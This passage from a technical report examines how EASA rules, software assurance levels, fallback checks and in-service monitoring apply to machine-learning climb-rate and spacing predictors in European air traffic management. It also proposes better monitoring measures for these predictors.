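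Responsibility is least clear after retraining. A certificate covers a design, but each airport's traffic determines what the model predicts there. The manufacturer and the provider have to settle with EASA beforehand whether new coefficients count as a new design or just new data. If they don't, the provider may be legally unable to install an update it needs for safety.

The rules are also changing. EASA consulted until 11 March 2026 on revised specifications for ground equipment. In July 2026 it published its responses to comments on amendments to Regulation 2017/373 (EASA's *Comment-Response Document (CRD) 2025-05 (A)* (2026)).

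### What EASA asks of a learned model

EASA's March 2024 concept paper covers learned models more fully, but it is guidance rather than law. EASA describes it as a first set of objectives, not yet definitive or detailed guidance. Applicants and authorities can use it to prepare an approval until rules exist.

Its safety objectives add to the ordinary assessment by requiring an applicant to examine what is specific to a learned model, such as its accuracy within its operational design domain, the uncertainty of its output and its behaviour at the edge of that domain. The assessment continues in service. The applicant decides beforehand which data to record, and sets target values, thresholds and evaluation periods that will show whether the design assumptions still hold. Under this approach, EUROCONTROL would have needed a measure of runs of wrong rates and a limit on them, instead of only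 stating in a table that wrong rates never occur for consecutive flights (assumption A-02).

EASA also sets an objective for safety risk mitigation, which concerns the fallback. EASA accepts that developers may not be able to explain a model fully or prove everything about how it learned. After completing the other work, the applicant therefore decides whether the remaining risk requires another layer of protection. EASA's main example is a monitor that checks the model's output in real time and switches to a conventional backup when necessary. Curtain's checks and the BADA calculation fit that description.

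This layer can compensate for gaps in explaining the model or assuring its training, but it can't replace the safety assessment. Only that assessment can show whether the backup would work when the model fails.

### Assurance levels and credit for a fallback

A software assurance level, or SWAL, determines how much evidence developers must produce about how they specified, built and tested a program. The levels run from SWAL 1, the strictest, to SWAL 4. The scheme comes from ED-153, a guideline by EUROCAE, the European body that writes standards for aviation electronics. The level depends on how severe the possible effect of a software failure is and how likely the failure is to lead to it, given the other defences.

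| Likelihood that a software failure leads to the effect | Accident | Serious incident | Major incident | Significant incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very possible | SWAL 1 | SWAL 2 | SWAL 3 | SWAL 4 |
| Possible | SWAL 2 | SWAL 3 | SWAL 3 | SWAL 4 |
| Very unlikely | SWAL 3 | SWAL 3 | SWAL 4 | SWAL 4 |
| Extremely unlikely | SWAL 4 | SWAL 4 | SWAL 4 | SWAL 4 |

The climb-rate function has SWAL 4 because requirement R-13 applies the level that the flight-planning and flow systems already had. Krastev doesn't derive the level from the predictor's failures. SWAL 4 is the lowest level, so the BADA fallback protects the services but could not have reduced the evidence required for the predictor.

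The spacing tool has a proposed level of SWAL 3, and a fallback can affect that level. Suppose analysts decide that a misplaced mark could, at worst, contribute to an accident, and that this is "possible". The table then gives SWAL 2. If the provider adds a check that rejects nearly all dangerous marks and shows the distance minimum instead, an accident becomes "very unlikely" and the level falls to SWAL 3.

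That one step matters because EASA's guidance foresees limiting learned components, for now, to software below SWAL 2. Under that guidance, the provider could use a learned model only if it received credit for the check, so it has a strong incentive to find that the fallback works.

The credit is justified only if the check and the model fail independently. Suppose the model is dangerously wrong for one pair of aircraft in 1,000 and the check misses one such error in 100. If the failures are independent, one pair in 100,000 gets a dangerous mark. But if a tenth of the model's errors come from a faulty wind feed that also misleads the check, the check misses all of those and the rate rises to about 11 in 100,000. Improving the check to miss only one in 1,000 of the other errors lowers the rate only to about 10 in 100,000. Giving the check its own source of wind data would help far more.

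COAST's conservative models use the headwind, as its machine-learning models do, so a wrong headwind value could affect both. The distance minimum does not depend on the wind, so it is a more independent fallback. In Curtain, the BADA calculation would earn no credit against a software crash, because it runs in the same process as the predictor.

EASA also rules out a lower assurance level for individual items inside the learned component. Developers can't, for example, put two networks in one component and give each a lower level because the other might catch its errors. Any reduction has to be justified by something outside the component.

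An assurance level also doesn't measure accuracy. The code that runs a network can meet every SWAL 3 requirement while the network's predictions for a new aircraft type are wrong. Krastev's requirements therefore include learning assurance (R-06), which covers the model's data and training, as well as an assurance level.

### Rulemaking in 2025 and 2026

EASA began to turn its guidance into rules on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA describes the notice as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that respond to the EU AI Act. The proposal covers assurance, human factors and ethics for AI that assists people or works with them, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

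The proposal sets general expectations for all of aviation. A second proposal will connect them to the rules for each domain, including air traffic management. The terms of reference list Regulation 2017/373 and both equipment regulations among the rules the task affects (EASA). AVweb reported on 10 September 2026 that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its replies or the second proposal. A provider introducing a learned predictor in late 2026 therefore still works under the existing change rules, with EASA's guidance as an aid.

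As EASA describes it in Halldale's article, the proposal would initially cap how critical a machine-learning system may be and require monitoring in service, and both measures affect fallbacks. Organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep records that investigators can trace.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a proposed third issue of its concept paper, with comments open until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, which a person may supervise remotely or not at all. The description of AI levels that EASA (2026) gave to Asia-Pacific regulators in September matters more to the two cases here. Level 0 covers AI that analyses information without interacting directly with a user and without being linked to decisions. The climb predictor meets the first condition, because nobody sees its rates,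 but not the second, because flow managers allocate departure slots from counts that depend on those rates. The spacing tool is a clearer case of Level 1, assistance to people, because it helps controllers decide.

The AI Act applies to air traffic equipment indirectly. Its requirements for high-risk systems include risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Under *Article 108* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), which has applied since 27 July 2026, lawmakers must take these requirements into account when they write aviation rules for AI used as a safety component. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, puts the same wording into seven articles of the EU's basic aviation law and leaves aviation's own approval procedures and authorities in place (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*).

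The Omnibus also postponed the general deadlines for high-risk systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for safety components of products such as lifts. The start date for an air traffic provider's duties will depend instead on when the EU adopts the aviation rules.

An industry group run jointly by EUROCAE and the US-based standards body SAE International has been writing a more detailed standard, ED-324/ARP6983, on how to develop and approve aviation products that contain machine learning. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA described the standard as still in progress and expected to draw on it for ways to meet the objectives. EASA's September 2026 account of its AI work doesn't mention the standard. A provider planning a project should therefore ask its authority whether following the standard,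 or a draft of it, would count as evidence.

In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), the FAA plans to work within existing aviation requirements, start with lower-risk uses and rely on industry standards where it can. It also distinguishes models that stay fixed after training from models that keep learning in service, which need different assurance.

Europe and the United States differ more institutionally than technically. In Europe, a provider presents its argument to a separate authority. In the United States, the FAA runs the air traffic service, and another FAA office oversees the service's safety. For a system such as SMART, outsiders depend more on what the FAA chooses to publish and on inquiries by Congress.

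### The 2021 monitoring criteria

Regulation 2017/373 requires every change assessment to set monitoring criteria for showing that the service continues to behave as specified. For the climb predictor, EUROCONTROL set criteria for the three measures of service performance.

For integrity, staff would count the reported incorrect outputs that they had investigated and traced to a predictor failure, over a rolling 12-month period. They would also measure recovery time, from when the technical helpdesk received a report until the service was correct again. For reliability, they would count unplanned interruptions caused by the trajectory-calculation error rate passing a set threshold. For availability, they would add up the hours lost in those interruptions.

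These criteria measure the effects that reach users, as a safety support assessment should. If BADA takes over and the trajectories are as good as before the change, users have received the specified service. But the criteria give poor warning that the predictor has failed. If it fails for three months and Curtain uses BADA for every flight, there are no incorrect outputs or interruptions, so the year's figures look perfect even though the services had no second source of rates during those months.

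A bias also goes unrecorded if nobody reports it. Even if somebody does, an investigator may find that the code worked correctly and hesitate to call the wrong rate a "failure" or "malfunction". The criterion counts only outputs in a normal operational environment, so it might exclude sudden changes in traffic like the one in 2020, which are when a learned model most needs monitoring.

Recovery time is counted from when a fault is reported, so it leaves out the time users received wrong data before the report. Suppose an airline introduces a new aircraft type on 1 March, a control centre reports misdirected flight plans on 20 April, and staff switch the type to BADA the next day. The recovery time is one day, but users received wrong data for 51 days.

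The 12-month count reacts slowly as well. If incidents rise from one a month to three, the total after the first month goes from 12 to 14. Chance alone often moves such a total by three or four, so staff would need several months to be confident that the incident rate had changed.

Failures that affect fewer flights than the interruption threshold do not count in the reliability or availability figures. If the threshold were 5% of flights, for example, the predictor could fail on 4%, or 1,200 flights a day, without affecting either figure.

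The most surprising omission from the monitoring criteria is a comparison with BADA, since the change was meant to produce more accurate trajectories than BADA. If the gain of about 5% disappeared two years after the launch, the monitoring figures would not show it.

### Measures that would show more

EUROCONTROL could add these measures with data that Curtain and the flow system already handle or could easily record.

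| Measure | What it would reveal | Who would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Reversion rate: the share of rates taken from BADA, by reason and aircraft type | A predictor that is failing while users notice nothing | Technical staff, every day |
| Runs of rejected predictions within one aircraft type, airline or airport | Errors with a common cause, contrary to A-02 | The engineer on duty, at once |
| Average error of the learned and the BADA rates after each flight, keeping its sign | A bias, or the loss of the accuracy gain | Developers, every week |
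| Time from the first affected flight to the correction | How long users received wrong data | Safety staff, after each incident |
| Failures of the BADA calculation, and hours with BADA as the only source | Whether the fallback still works, and how long the services have relied on it alone | Managers who decide how urgent a repair is |

Runs of rejections are a good warning because chance rarely produces them. If Curtain rejects 1% of predictions at random and handles 30,000 flights a day, three rejections in a row will occur about once a month, and four in a row about once in nine years. An alarm set to go off at four in a row would almost always mean that the rejections had a shared cause. A new type with 600 flights a day could set it off within about ten minutes. Staff would have to count runs separately for each type, because flights of other types would otherwise break them up.

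The number of consecutive rejections that triggers the alarm has to suit how often the check rejects predictions. If Curtain rejected 10% of predictions, as it roughly does at the looser setting in the BADA example, four rejections in a row would occur by chance nearly three times a day. Seven in a row would occur about once a year, so seven would be the better limit.

The reversion rate falls when the predictor improves, but also when somebody loosens the threshold or the check stops working. Staff could distinguish these cases by regularly sending Curtain a few deliberately wrong rates in a test system and confirming that it rejects them. Only the comparison with flown trajectories can reveal believable errors that pass the check.

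Flow managers and control centres don't need all of these figures, but they should know when many flights in a sector have gone back to BADA, especially if they now plan closer to the sector's limit. EASA could use the same data to check whether the assumptions it accepted still hold. Its 2026 paper for regulators recommends asking how a provider detects performance degradation, data drift and unexpected behaviour after deployment.

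For the spacing tool, a provider would track the errors after landing and the share of aircraft pairs that go to the conservative models, because a sudden rise in that share would reduce capacity.

### How much evidence is enough

EASA wants evidence in proportion to the safety risk and to how much people rely on the system. It applies the same reasoning to AI tools that aviation organisations use in their own work. Such a tool needs its own qualification if a safety activity relies on its output unchecked, but may not need it if somebody fully and independently verifies the output. EASA also says that AI must not lower safety expectations, and suggests that regulators ask whether the evidence covers abnormal and rare conditions as well as normal ones.

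The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, is stricter. In Halldale's article, it argues that AI in safety systems and air traffic control must meet the same standards as any other system. It considers a "black box" whose processing nobody can follow unsuitable for these uses, because people must be able to examine a system after a failure and correct it. Under this rule, a good fallback would not be enough to justify EUROCONTROL's deep network for climb rates. COAST's linear models of flying time would be more likely to qualify, since an engineer can read their coefficients, though its buffer models are harder to follow.

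Providers and developers tend to base their arguments on what they can measure. EUROCONTROL's team set only a qualitative requirement because it held that nobody could credibly estimate the gain in accuracy before an operational evaluation. De Petris and colleagues suggest comparing a spacing model's errors with present practice, which an airport can do using thousands of landings, but proving that the strictest SESAR limit for wrong marks is met would take more than a decade.

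The comparison with present practice is little help in assessing rare failures that don't occur in today's practice. Rare failures are contentious in ordinary software too. After the 2023 failure, NATS and the regulator's panel disagreed over how much testing was reasonable.

A provider can narrow the gap by running the predictor in parallel before using its output. Curtain would compute each trajectory with both the BADA rate and the learned rate, send users only the BADA version, and compare both with the flown path. After a year, EUROCONTROL would have results for every season and most new aircraft types, and no user would have depended on a learned rate. It would still lack evidence on how flow managers behave once they trust better forecasts, because it could gather that only after the switch.
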